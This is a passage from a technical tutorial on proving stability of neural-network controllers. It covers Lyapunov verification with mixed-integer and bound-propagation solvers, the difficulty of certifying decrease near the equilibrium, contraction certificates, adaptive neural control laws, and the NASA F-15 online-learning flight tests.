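y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver first allows any value of a between 0 and 1, which turns the four constraints into the triangle relaxation described earlier. If the relaxed problem is inconclusive, the solver picks one of the binary variables and solves the problem with it fixed at 0 and then at 1.

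We can try this on the running example by replacing tanh with a clamp that limits x to the range from −1 to 1, and taking V = |x|. For x between 0.1 and 9, the clamp equals x − ReLU(x − 1), so there is one binary variable, a. When a = 0, x is at most 1 and V changes by −0.9x, which is at most −0.09. When a = 1, x is at least 1 and V changes by 0.1x − 1, which is at most −0.1. V therefore decreases throughout the interval.

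The proof is valid only if the limits L and U are correct. On the larger interval from 0.1 to 12, for example, the state 11 is a counterexample. If U is set to 5, every state above 6 violates the constraints, so the program cannot represent that counterexample.

The decrease condition includes V at both x and the next state, so the program needs one binary variable for each undecided neuron in the controller and two for each undecided neuron in V. For a pendulum, Yang and colleagues trained a V with 40 neurons and a controller with 32, which would require up to 112 binary variables.

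The plant has to be piecewise linear as well, and most plants are not. Some earlier methods assumed that a ReLU network describes the plant exactly. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, removed this assumption by enclosing the plant between linear functions. They divide the box into subregions and, in each one, require the next state to lie between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. If the plant is Lipschitz with constant λ, valid bounds for its j-th component are

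fⱼ(l) ± λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − lᵢ),

where l is the lowest corner of the subregion. Where the function is convex or concave in one variable and monotone in the others, chords and tangents give tighter bounds. The program may then return a counterexample that is valid for the bounds but not for the plant. In that case, the method splits only the subregion where this happened.

For the cart-pole, the method initially divides the ranges of the pole's angle and angular speed into steps of 0.1, giving about 400 subregions, with finer ones near the upright position. Dividing the state space this way lets the method handle a broad class of plants, but the networks must use ReLU or another piecewise linear activation.

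Wu and colleagues also ran their training method with dReal in place of the mixed-integer solver. On the pendulum, training and verification took 6 seconds in total with dReal and 8 with the mixed-integer solver. On a path-tracking task, the method took 14 seconds with the mixed-integer solver, but no run with dReal succeeded within the 600-second limit. On the cart-pole, training took 0.9 hours on average with the mixed-integer solver and had not succeeded after two hours with dReal.

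### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the linear bounds and input splitting described earlier to V(x) − V(g(x)), rather than solving for the network's values. The proof is complete when the lower bound is positive on every piece of the box. Computing each bound takes about as much computation as one gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues.

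The verifier first runs a gradient search for counterexamples, because a single one makes the proof impossible. It repeats the search on the smaller boxes during splitting. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no result.

The choice of which side to split greatly affects the speed. Splitting the longest side is simple but can waste effort on a variable that hardly matters. The tutorial gives a better rule, which multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and splits the side with the largest product. For example, if the bound is 5x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the sides have lengths 1 and 4, the products are 5 and 0.4, so the rule splits x₁ even though its side is shorter.

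This approach accepts any function built from operations for which the verifier has linear bounds. The tutorial lists ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and GELU among the activations, and sine, cosine, exponentials, square roots, products and quotients for the plant. For a product xy with x ≥ l and y ≥ m, one valid lower bound is

xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The error is (x − l)(y − m), which is at most the product of the two interval widths. Halving both intervals therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter. Because such errors approach zero as the boxes shrink, the method eventually succeeds whenever the inequality holds with some positive margin throughout the box, although this can take far too long to be practical.

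### Requiring the decrease only where it matters

A verifier of this kind checks boxes, but the certified region is a sublevel set whose shape depends on V. Earlier methods therefore required V to fall throughout the box and then looked for a sublevel set inside it. Yang and colleagues instead give the verifier a condition with an exception. For every x in the box B, either

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B,

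or

V(x) ≥ c.

The certified region S is the part of the box where V(x) < c. States with V(x) ≥ c are outside S and need no further checks. At every state in S, V must fall by the fraction κ, and the next state must be in the box. By the earlier argument for sublevel sets, S is forward-invariant and every trajectory starting in it converges.

In the running example, suppose V = x² and the box runs from −12 to 12. V rises at x = 11, so the older condition fails on this box, and a designer would have to find a smaller one. The new condition holds with c = 81 and κ = 0.02, because V falls by at least 2 per cent per step where |x| < 9, and the states farther out are exempt because they have V ≥ 81. Choosing a better box is easy in one dimension, but in six dimensions nobody knows the shape of the region of attraction in advance. For their six-state planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues report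 that a gradient search always found counterexamples to the older condition during training, so there was nothing to verify.

The other gain is that S can extend to the faces of the box. The loop x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) on a square, mentioned earlier, comes from a *single integrator*, a plant whose state changes in proportion to the input:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 u(k), u = −x.

With V = x₁² + x₂², each step multiplies V by 0.81, which satisfies the condition for κ = 0.1. V is at most 2 in the square, so with any c above 2 the exception never applies and S is the whole square. A method that requires the sublevel set to fit inside the square can use only the set where V ≤ 1, and the share of the region left out grows with the number of state components. For the same loop with eight components, the largest ball that fits in the cube covers only 1.6 per cent of it.

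The method of Wu and colleagues guards against steps that leave the box, so it seems unfair that Yang and colleagues count it among those that do not guarantee an invariant set. Wu and colleagues compute how far one step from inside the box can reach, minimise V over the shell between the box and that distance, and choose c below the minimum. A step from the resulting set can't leave the box, because it would land in the shell, where V is above c, and each step lowers V. The set is therefore invariant, but it can't extend to the faces of the box as S can.

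The verifier splits the condition into a list of statements, each of the form "this inequality holds or V(x) ≥ c". One statement covers the decrease, and two per state component require the next state to stay inside the box, so there are 13 statements for six components and 17 for eight. A small box passes a statement as soon as the bounds prove either part of it.

To choose c, Yang and colleagues start from the value used in training, enlarge or shrink it until they have one value that passes and one that fails, and then halve the gap repeatedly. Every trial repeats the whole verification. Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this repetition by adjusting the thresholds during a single run. If the search finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, the verifier moves the threshold inwards to exclude it. Boxes that have already passed need no further check, because a tighter threshold only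 removes states from the set that must satisfy the condition.

### Bounds on gradients for continuous time

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)). The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extends α,β-CROWN to do this. The verifier represents V as a chain of simple operations and uses the chain rule to add an operation for each one's derivative. This produces a larger network that includes the gradient of V, and the verifier can bound it by the usual backward procedure.

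The new operations need their own tight linear bounds. For example, the derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which lies between 0.42 and 1 when z is between −1 and 1. A verifier that treated the two factors of tanh(z) · tanh(z) as unrelated numbers between −0.76 and 0.76 would compute a range of 0.42 to 1.58 for the derivative. Li and colleagues therefore bound the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid directly, and report that these bounds are much tighter than those assembled from existing operations.

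Li and colleagues compared the extended α,β-CROWN verifier with dReal on six two-dimensional problems. α,β-CROWN took between 3 and 4 seconds on each, while dReal took between 114 seconds and almost 11 hours. They report a speed-up of 40 to 10,000 times, but their figures for one of the path-tracking problems show a speed-up of only 30 times. dReal returned no answer for the cart-pole, which has four state components.

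Continuous time remains harder than discrete time for this kind of verifier. The continuous-time condition uses the dot product of V's gradient and the state's rate of change, which contains one product for each state component, and each product adds error. The discrete-time condition needs no gradient because it only compares two values of V.

### Run times and the number of state components

Dividing each axis of a box into 100 parts gives 10⁴ cells for a state with two components, 10¹² for six and 10¹⁶ for eight. A verifier that could bound a million cells per second would finish the first grid in a hundredth of a second, the second in 12 days and the third in 317 years.

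Instead of using a uniform grid, the verifier keeps large boxes where V falls by a wide margin and splits them only where the margin is small. The table gives α,β-CROWN's run times for discrete-time systems, from Yang and colleagues, and for continuous-time systems, from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues.

| Plant | State components | Time model | Run time | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
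| Pendulum | 2 | discrete | 33 s | region of attraction |
| Path tracking | 2 | discrete | 39 s | region of attraction |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | discrete | 94 s | region of attraction |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | discrete | 1.1 h | region of attraction |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | discrete | 8.9 h | region of attraction |
| Pendulum | 2 | continuous | 4 s | convergence to a small set |
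| Cart-pole | 4 | continuous | 21 h | convergence to a small set |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | continuous | 58 h | invariance of one set |

If a computer could check a million cells per second, in 8.9 hours it could cover a uniform grid with only about 20 cells per axis in eight dimensions. The proof succeeded partly because the networks and the region were small. The lidar quadrotor's controller and state estimator have 16 neurons each, and the Lyapunov function V is quadratic. The region is a box that allows the height to deviate by 10 centimetres and the tilt by 36 degrees.

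Four of this system's eight components describe the quadrotor, and the other four are the errors in estimating them. The lidar measures distance along six rays, up to 5 metres. The distance formula divides the height by the cosine of an angle and then limits the result, so it is not a polynomial, and Yang and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods cannot handle it.

The size of the region matters as much as the number of components. Yang and colleagues also checked the cart-pole networks of Wu and colleagues. The check took 129 seconds with α,β-CROWN and 448 seconds with the original mixed-integer solver. Verifying the continuous-time cart-pole in the table took about 600 times as long as the α,β-CROWN check, but its certified region has roughly 15,000 times the volume. With six components, doubling the width of the box in every direction multiplies the number of cells of a given size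 by 64.

The largest state for which any of these methods has verified a region of attraction has eight components. Wu and colleagues reported success with a six-state aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found that the earlier code had skipped part of the box, so the largest system that method has verified is the four-state cart-pole. Work from 2025 enlarged the regions and extended the verifier to continuous time but did not go beyond eight components. The invariance proof for the six-state quadrotor in the table covers only the band where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, which is enough to show that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2.

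The limit applies to verifiers that split a box of states into cells. Korda's semidefinite programs don't need this splitting and have handled systems with 50 state variables, but they require a polynomial description of the closed loop. The matrix inequalities for sector bounds also avoid splitting, but they must hold for many networks besides the one in use.

One improvement in the 2026 tutorial, Clip-and-Verify, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a box instead of only splitting it. This could help with the threshold condition, because a corner of a box needs no further check if a linear lower bound on V exceeds c there.

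### Why the equilibrium is the hardest place

At the equilibrium, V and its decrease are both zero, so the strict inequality fails there. Close to the equilibrium the inequality holds, but the margin is tiny. In the running example with V = x², the next state is close to 0.1x when x is small, so V falls by about 0.99x², or about one millionth at x = 0.001.

Splitting the box does not remove the difficulty. On the interval from 0 to a small number b, interval arithmetic gives x² ≥ 0 and V(g(x)) ≤ 0.01b², so the lower bound on the decrease is −0.01b² and the check fails. After a split in the middle, the outer half passes because x² is at least 0.25b² there, but the inner half fails with a bound of −0.0025b². Each further split leaves a smaller interval starting at 0 that fails in the same way, because the error in the bound shrinks exactly as fast as the margin.

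**A fixed tolerance.** The simplest remedy is to let V rise by a small amount ε, so that the verifier checks

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ε.

Close to the equilibrium, ε is larger than V itself, so the condition rules out almost nothing. Suppose the controller in the running example has a small output bias, u = −tanh(x) + 0.0001. Then x = 0 is no longer an equilibrium, but V = x² rises by only 10⁻⁸ there, so the check passes with ε = 10⁻⁶, the tolerance in one of the tutorial's code examples.

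Applying the condition repeatedly, as with disturbances, shows that V ends up between 0 and ε/κ. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the state stays within about 0.003 of the target in the long run. This is called ultimate boundedness, and it is enough for many machines. Without the fraction κ, even this guarantee is lost, because the condition V(g(x)) < V(x) + ε, which the tutorial gives as a simplified first example, would allow V to rise by almost ε at every step forever.

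Wu and colleagues do not check the small cube around the origin where every component of x is smaller than ε in magnitude. Everywhere else in the box, they require V to be positive and to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step. A trajectory that starts in the invariant set then reaches the cube within about V(x(0))/ζ steps, since V would otherwise become negative.

The state can leave the cube again, because nobody has checked what happens inside it. Wu and colleagues limit how far it can go by using the Lipschitz constants of V, the plant and the controller. If the controller gives the exact input at the equilibrium, the state stays where V ≤ Kε from then on, with

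K = max{L_V, 1} · L_f · max{1, L_π}.

For the running example with V = |x|, the constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 2.1 and L_π = 1, so a cube with ε = 0.1 gives |x| ≤ 0.21. The product of these constants may be large for a deep network, and the argument works only if Kε is below the threshold of the certified region.

They also prove that the state ends up as close to the equilibrium as desired if ε is small enough. This requires a successful check at that smaller ε, so one check at ε = 0.1 proves convergence only to the corresponding neighbourhood. That neighbourhood is not always negligible compared with the certified region. For the cart-pole, Wu and colleagues give the excluded cube as 0.01 per cent of the box, but the cube has a volume of 0.0016 and the certified region averages only 0.021. The cube therefore takes up about 8 per cent of the region and is roughly half as wide as the region.

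In continuous time, the theorem by Li and colleagues described earlier excludes a sublevel set V ≤ c₁ instead of a cube. Trajectories that enter this set cannot leave it, but they might settle into a small oscillation inside it.

**A quadratic function near the equilibrium.** Full convergence follows if a second proof takes over inside the excluded set. Write the loop as g(x) = Mx + r(x), where M is the linearisation and the remainder satisfies ‖r(x)‖ ≤ q‖x‖² near the equilibrium. Solve the Lyapunov equation MᵀPM − P = −Q for P. Then xᵀPx falls at every state x ≠ 0 near the equilibrium for which

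2q‖MᵀP‖ ‖x‖ + q²‖P‖ ‖x‖² < λ_min(Q),

where λ_min(Q) is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. This inequality gives a definite radius, and the largest ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c inside it is a certified region with no hole at the centre. If the excluded set of the neural V lies inside that ellipsoid, the two proofs join. The neural V brings the state into the ellipsoid, and the quadratic function brings it to the equilibrium. The two functions need not agree anywhere, because a trajectory has to enter the ellipsoid only once.

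In the running example, the sharper estimate |x − tanh(x)| ≤ |x|³/3 gives |g(x)| ≤ 0.1|x| + |x|³/3, which is less than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < 1.64. An excluded neighbourhood of radius 0.1 is well within that 1.64 limit.

The approach needs a derivative at the equilibrium and a proven bound on the remainder. It therefore cannot be used with the bias-free ReLU controller that Wu and colleagues suggest, because that controller has kinks at the equilibrium.

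**Extra splitting.** Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN so that it prefers to cut through the equilibrium, which then lies at the corners of boxes instead of inside one. Linear bounds can be exact at such a corner. Take V = |x| and the interval from 0 to 0.5. The chord of tanh on this interval passes through zero and has slope 0.924, so V falls by at least

0.924x − 0.1x = 0.824x.

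This bound is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so it proves the decrease on the whole interval without a tolerance or an excluded neighbourhood. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 the same method fails because the upper line for |g(x)| is a positive constant.

This works because |x| has a corner at the equilibrium and its decrease is proportional to x. With V = x², the verifier needs a linear lower bound on x² and a linear upper bound on V(g(x)). If it computes the two separately, the lower bound minus the upper bound is negative somewhere in every interval that touches zero, so extra splitting alone would never finish. With n state components, the cuts also leave 2ⁿ boxes touching the equilibrium, or 256 for eight components.

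Yang and colleagues use a quadratic V in both quadrotor proofs. Li and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that Yang and colleagues excluded a rectangle around the origin. Yang and colleagues describe the extra splitting in their own paper but don't mention excluding a rectangle. If they did exclude one, their results in six and eight dimensions prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target, unless a separate argument covers the rectangle.

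### Contraction instead of a Lyapunov function

A *contraction certificate* compares trajectories with one another instead of with the equilibrium. A loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. If a contracting loop maps a closed set into itself, the set contains exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in the set converges to that equilibrium.

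Ordinary distance is often the wrong measure, so the certificate includes a positive definite matrix M(x), possibly computed by a neural network, which sets how distance counts near x. The traditional discrete-time test is a matrix inequality that uses the derivative of the loop. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a version with single numbers, which α,β-CROWN can check. For some factor ρ below 1, it requires

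(g(x) − g(y))ᵀ M(g(x)) (g(x) − g(y)) ≤ ρ² (x − y)ᵀ M(x) (x − y)

for all pairs of states in a forward-invariant set that are less than some fixed distance apart. Nearby pairs are enough, because a path of short steps connects any two states in the set. The condition uses no derivative of g, so it also covers ReLU controllers.

In the running example with M = 1, contraction requires the slope of the loop, 0.1 + tanh²(x), to stay below 1, which holds for |x| < 1.82. The proof doesn't require knowing where the equilibrium is. Adding a bias of 0.09 to the controller's output leaves the slope unchanged, and the interval from −1.8 to 1.8 still maps into itself. Every trajectory in the interval therefore converges to the new equilibrium near 0.10, even though V = x² is no longer a Lyapunov function for that equilibrium.

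The certified region is smaller than with V = x², which certified nearly everything up to 10. Two trajectories that start at 5 and 6 move to about 4.5 and 5.6, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.1 even though both eventually reach zero. A matrix M(x) that gives more weight to distances far from the origin can offset this growth, but someone has to find it. Showing that the set is forward-invariant also requires a separate proof, for which the tutorial uses the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function.

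The check is larger because it runs over pairs of states, so a plant with six state components needs a search over 12 variables. The vanishing margin is also a problem here, because both sides of the inequality are zero whenever x and y coincide. This happens at every state in the set, rather than at a single state as in the Lyapunov condition.

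## What can be proved when the network keeps learning while it controls?

The proofs so far apply to networks whose weights are fixed. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its weights during operation, for example when wing damage changes how an aircraft responds. A certificate for one set of weights does not cover the next, and an hour-long verification is too slow to repeat after every update. *Adaptive neural control* therefore proves stability for the learning rule rather than for particular weights. The weights become part of the closed loop's state, so the Lyapunov function V must depend on them.

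### The basic derivation

Let the plant be ẋ = f(x) + u with a single number as its state, where the designer does not know f. Suppose that

f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + ε(x).

Here φ is a vector of fixed activation functions, W holds the *ideal weights*, and ε is the approximation error that remains even with those weights. The controller has only an estimate Ŵ of W, and uses

u = −kx − Ŵᵀφ(x), with k > 0.

The first term is ordinary feedback, and the second cancels the current estimate of f. With the weight error W̃ = W − Ŵ, the loop becomes

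ẋ = −kx + W̃ᵀφ(x) + ε(x).

Take V = ½x² + W̃ᵀW̃/(2γ), where γ > 0 will be the learning rate. Since W is constant, W̃ changes at the rate −dŴ/dt, and

V̇ = −kx² + xε + W̃ᵀ(φ(x)x − (1/γ) dŴ/dt).

The last term is the troublesome one, because W̃ is unknown. The designer can make it vanish by choosing the update law

dŴ/dt = γφ(x)x,

which leaves V̇ = −kx² + xε. The law needs only x and φ(x), both of which the controller can compute. Its purpose is to remove the unknown term from V̇, and nothing in the derivation forces the weights to approach W. If ε is zero, V never rises and x converges to zero by LaSalle's theorem, but Ŵ may settle at other values that also hold the plant there.

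If ε is not zero but never exceeds ε̄ in magnitude, then

V̇ ≤ −|x|(k|x| − ε̄),

so V is certain to fall only while |x| > ε̄/k. Closer to the target it may rise. The state cannot absorb much of that rise while it stays in this narrow band, so the weight error has to.

### Weight drift

The weights can grow without limit. Let the plant be ẋ = 0.1x + u, a continuous-time relative of the running example, and let the network have one neuron, φ(x) = tanh(x), with weight ŵ. Let γ = 5 and k = 0.05, which makes the ordinary feedback too weak on its own. A constant disturbance of 0.1, such as a steady wind, then keeps the state away from zero. The update 5x tanh(x) is positive whenever x is not zero, so the weight keeps increasing. Once ŵ is large, x is about 0.1/ŵ and the weight grows at a rate of about 0.05/ŵ². The weight therefore grows with the cube root of time, reaching about 5 after 1,000 seconds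 and 53 after a million, although any weight above 0.05 would, together with the feedback, offset the plant's own growth near zero.

All this time the state moves closer to zero, so the controller seems to be improving even as it tolerates less delay. The weight acts as a feedback gain, and the loop ẋ = −gx becomes unstable if its feedback is delayed by more than π/(2g) seconds, which is 30 milliseconds for g = 53. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, describes the same pattern, in which the disturbance and the control signal stay bounded while the adaptive parameter does not.

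### Dead zones, projection and leakage

A *dead zone* stops the learning while |x| is below some threshold d. Beyond d, the update law uses only the excess x_d, which is x − d for positive x and x + d for negative x. If we also replace x by x_d in V, the same calculation gives V̇ = x_d(−kx + ε), which is at most −kx_d² if d ≥ ε̄/k. V never rises, so the weights stay bounded and x converges to the dead zone. However, the designer has to know a bound on ε and accept any error smaller than d.

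*Projection* keeps Ŵ inside a chosen convex set, such as a ball. When an update would carry Ŵ out of the set, the update law drops the outward component. If W lies in the set, dropping this component cannot increase V̇, so the proof remains valid. Ŵ can still drift within the set and may end up at its edge.

*Leakage* pulls the weights back towards zero:

dŴ/dt = γ(φ(x)x − σŴ), with σ > 0.

This adds σW̃ᵀŴ to V̇, which is at most ½σ‖W‖² − ½σ‖W̃‖². Since xε is at most ½kx² + ε̄²/(2k), we get

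V̇ ≤ −αV + β, with α = min(k, γσ) and β = ε̄²/(2k) + ½σ‖W‖².

V therefore decays towards the range below β/α, and |x| ends up no larger than about √(2β/α). This property is called ultimate boundedness, and it also holds for the weight error.

Leakage counteracts learning even without a disturbance. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.01, the weight decays whenever the state x is close to zero, and once the weight drops below 0.05, x starts to move away from zero again. The state settles at about 0.022 or −0.022, where learning and leakage balance. Without leakage, it would converge to zero.

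Another option is to strengthen the control law instead of restraining the weights. *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller* (2023) adds the term −k_s sgn(x), which pushes the state towards the target (here taken to be zero) with constant force k_s. This adds −k_s|x| to V̇. If k_s is at least ε̄, V̇ is at most −kx² and the state converges to zero despite the approximation error. But the input jumps by 2k_s each time x changes sign, which is hard on a real actuator.

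### The conditions behind the guarantee

A network can approximate a continuous function closely only on a closed and bounded set of states. In the example, f(x) = 0.1x and the network can output only multiples of tanh(x). With the ideal weight 0.1, the error is at most 0.024 for |x| ≤ 1 but 0.20 for |x| ≤ 3, and it grows without limit as |x| increases. The bound ε̄ therefore holds only while the state stays in such a set, but the proof is supposed to show that the state stays there.

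The way out is again a sublevel set of V, now one that includes the weights. Suppose |ε| ≤ ε̄ holds for |x| ≤ R, and choose a level c with

β/α ≤ c ≤ ½R².

If V starts at or below c, then |x| ≤ √(2c) ≤ R, so the bound on ε holds. At V = c the inequality gives V̇ ≤ 0, so V cannot rise past c and the state never leaves the set.

For R = 1, with the gains used above, β/α is 0.115, which is below ½, so the proof succeeds. If the weight starts at zero, the proof covers nearly every starting state between −1 and 1 and shows that the state ends up within about 0.48 of the target. The state actually settles at 0.022, so the proven band is more than 20 times too wide.

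For R = 3 the same calculation fails because it gives a band of 4.0, which is wider than the set. But the ideal weight W appears only in the proof, so we can choose a different value without changing the controller. With W = 0.23, the error is at most 0.075 on the larger set, the band shrinks to 1.5, and the proof succeeds.

The ideal weights must also be bounded, because β depends on ‖W‖ and projection needs a set that contains W. This limits how closely tanh neurons can approximate a function that jumps, such as dry friction, because a closer fit requires larger weights.

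The network learns f because the designer does not know it, so the designer cannot do this arithmetic and must assume ε̄ and the bound on W rather than compute them. The theorem then guarantees that some band exists but does not give its width. This guarantee is weaker than the verified regions of a fixed network, where every constant comes from a known model.

### Weights inside the activation function

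The derivation also relied on the network's output being linear in the weights being learned. This is true only for the output layer. Let f(x) = w tanh(hx), where the inner weight h is unknown as well. The error between f and its estimate is no longer a known function times a weight error, so the designer expands it in a Taylor series around the current estimates:

w tanh(hx) − ŵ tanh(ĥx) = tanh(ĥx) w̃ + ŵx tanh′(ĥx) h̃ + r.

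The first two terms are linear in the weight errors w̃ = w − ŵ and h̃ = h − ĥ. They can be cancelled as before, by the updates

dŵ/dt = γ tanh(ĥx)x and dĥ/dt = γŵx tanh′(ĥx)x.

The remainder r stays in V̇ and acts like additional approximation error. It need not be small. Suppose w = ŵ = 1, h = 2 and ĥ = 1. At x = 1 the estimate is wrong by 0.20, but the linear terms give 0.42, so the remainder is −0.22, which is larger in magnitude than the error itself.

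For tanh, the remainder satisfies

|r| ≤ 2|w| + |ŵh̃x|,

because tanh never changes by more than 2 and its slope never exceeds 1. For ReLU, the first term becomes |wh̃x|, which has no fixed limit. ReLU also has no Taylor expansion at its kink, and on the inactive side its slope is zero. If w = 1, h = 1 and ĥ = −1, then for positive x the plant has f(x) = x while the network outputs zero. Both updates are zero too, so the network learns nothing and the whole of f ends up in the remainder.

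Published proofs make corresponding assumptions. *Neural Network-Based Adaptive Event-Triggered Control for Dual-Arm Unmanned Aerial Manipulator Systems* (2026) uses bounds on the weight estimates and on the activation's slope. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts one chosen layer after a fault, assumes bounded, continuously differentiable activations. It attributes the boundedness to spectral normalisation, which rescales the weight matrices, but this rescaling bounds a ReLU layer's output only if the layer's input is bounded.

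### From one hidden layer to deep networks

In the 1990s, Frank Lewis and colleagues derived update laws of this kind for robot arms, using networks with one hidden layer and adding damping to keep the weights bounded. Extending the approach to deep networks took much longer, because an error in one layer passes through the activations of all the later ones. In *Lyapunov-Based Real-Time and Iterative Adjustment of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sun, Greene and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adapting only the output layer in real time and retraining the inner layers from collected data.

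The same year, Patil, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov-Derived Control and Adaptive Update Laws for Inner and Outer Layer Weights*, gave what they describe as the first Lyapunov-derived update laws for every layer of a deep network. These laws allow non-smooth activations such as ReLU. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (2024), from the same group, explains that the method applies the Taylor approximation layer by layer and chooses the update laws to cancel the terms that couple the layers. It extends the method to networks with shortcut connections, which let a signal skip some layers.

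With all weights collected in one vector θ and the network written as Φ(x, θ), the law takes a compact form, which *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses for one of its three networks:

dθ̂/dt = proj(γΦ′(x, θ̂)ᵀe − γσθ̂).

Here e is the tracking error, the difference between the state and the trajectory it should follow, and Φ′ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Ordinary backpropagation computes the product Φ′ᵀe, so the law is a gradient step driven by the tracking error, with leakage and projection added. The remainder has a constant bound only if the weights and the state are bounded. Projection guarantees that the weights are bounded, and the proof has to use a sublevel set to establish that the state is.

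Later work extends the approach to other architectures. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a transformer. In *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control* (2025), Shen, Xue and colleagues use a network built from learnable functions that an engineer can plot and inspect. They claim that the tracking error converges to zero, rather than only to a band around zero.

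### When do the weights converge?

The tracking error can become small without the network having learned f. In the basic derivation, V̇ contains no term that shrinks W̃, and learning stops as soon as x reaches zero. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that when a controller works well, the learning algorithm receives hardly any signal except measurement noise, and the weights may then diverge. The classical remedy is *persistent excitation*, which means moving the plant enough, indefinitely, to identify every weight, but this movement makes the control worse.

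Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Adaptive Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Network (Lb-DNN) Controller*, note that the earlier laws for deep networks gave guarantees only for the tracking error, and add a prediction error to the update. *Concurrent learning* goes further by storing past data. If yᵢ is the value of f inferred at an earlier state xᵢ, the basic law gains the term

γ₁ Σ φ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − Ŵᵀφ(xᵢ)).

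With no approximation error, this gives

V̇ = −kx² − (γ₁/γ) W̃ᵀ(Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ)W̃.

If the matrix in brackets is positive definite, V falls whenever the state or the weights are wrong, so both converge. In the one-neuron example, a single nonzero stored state is enough. The data need to vary only for a limited time, after which the plant can rest. However, inferring yᵢ requires an estimate of the state's rate of change, and noise can make that estimate inaccurate.

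*Concurrent Learning for System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all layers of a deep network. It proves that the weights converge to a neighbourhood of their ideal values, provided that Φ′ varies enough over a finite period. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) points out that this condition can be impossible to meet, because continuous symmetries among the weights can make the corresponding matrix singular. With ReLU, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the two versions can't be distinguished from data. Discrete symmetries are less harmful. Reversing the signs of all weights into and out of a tanh neuron also leaves the output unchanged, but the two versions lie far apart, so the weights can still converge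 to one of them.

*LyLA-Therm* (2025) instead adds random noise to the updates to keep exploring different weights. Because of this noise, it guarantees that the tracking and weight errors are ultimately bounded with some probability, rather than with certainty.

### The F-15 programme

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System tested online learning on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, two extra control surfaces ahead of the wing. Lyapunov analysis had a different role in each of the programme's two generations of controller.

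In the first generation, a self-organising network learned corrections to the aerodynamic coefficients that the flight controller used. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived Lyapunov proofs that learning converges within a bounded time for this type of network and two others. These proofs assume that the data do not vary over time, but a failure in flight changes the data abruptly. They also cover only the learning, and the control loop can be unstable even when the learning converges.

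For changing data, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe a monitor in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. It computes Lyapunov-like functions of the network's state during flight and warns of unstable learning. They combine it with a detector, trained on 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, that flags unfamiliar data. In simulation, the detector responded when a stabilator (the movable tailplane) jammed and, more strongly, when an aileron lost half its surface. Such a monitor can give a useful warning, but it does not prove stability, because it checks V only along the path flown so far.

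The second-generation controller adjusted the aircraft's commands directly. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006) describe its three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the inputs, and the pitch network has only seven inputs. The design came with a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The proof needs no Taylor expansion because the output is linear in the weights. The update law ran 80 times a second and included a damping term proportional to the error. The flight version also had dead zones and fixed limits on the weights.

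Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights in which the pilots simulated a failure by changing how the canards respond to the angle of attack. This response normally keeps the aircraft neutrally stable. Multiplying it by a negative number makes the aircraft harder to stabilise, and at −1.75 the aircraft was barely stable without adaptation. Bosworth measured the *phase margin*, the additional phase lag that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The table includes the extra delay that the loop can tolerate, which is the phase margin divided by the frequency at which it applies.

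| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation | Tolerable delay, no adaptation | Tolerable delay, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown | 0.12 s | not flown |

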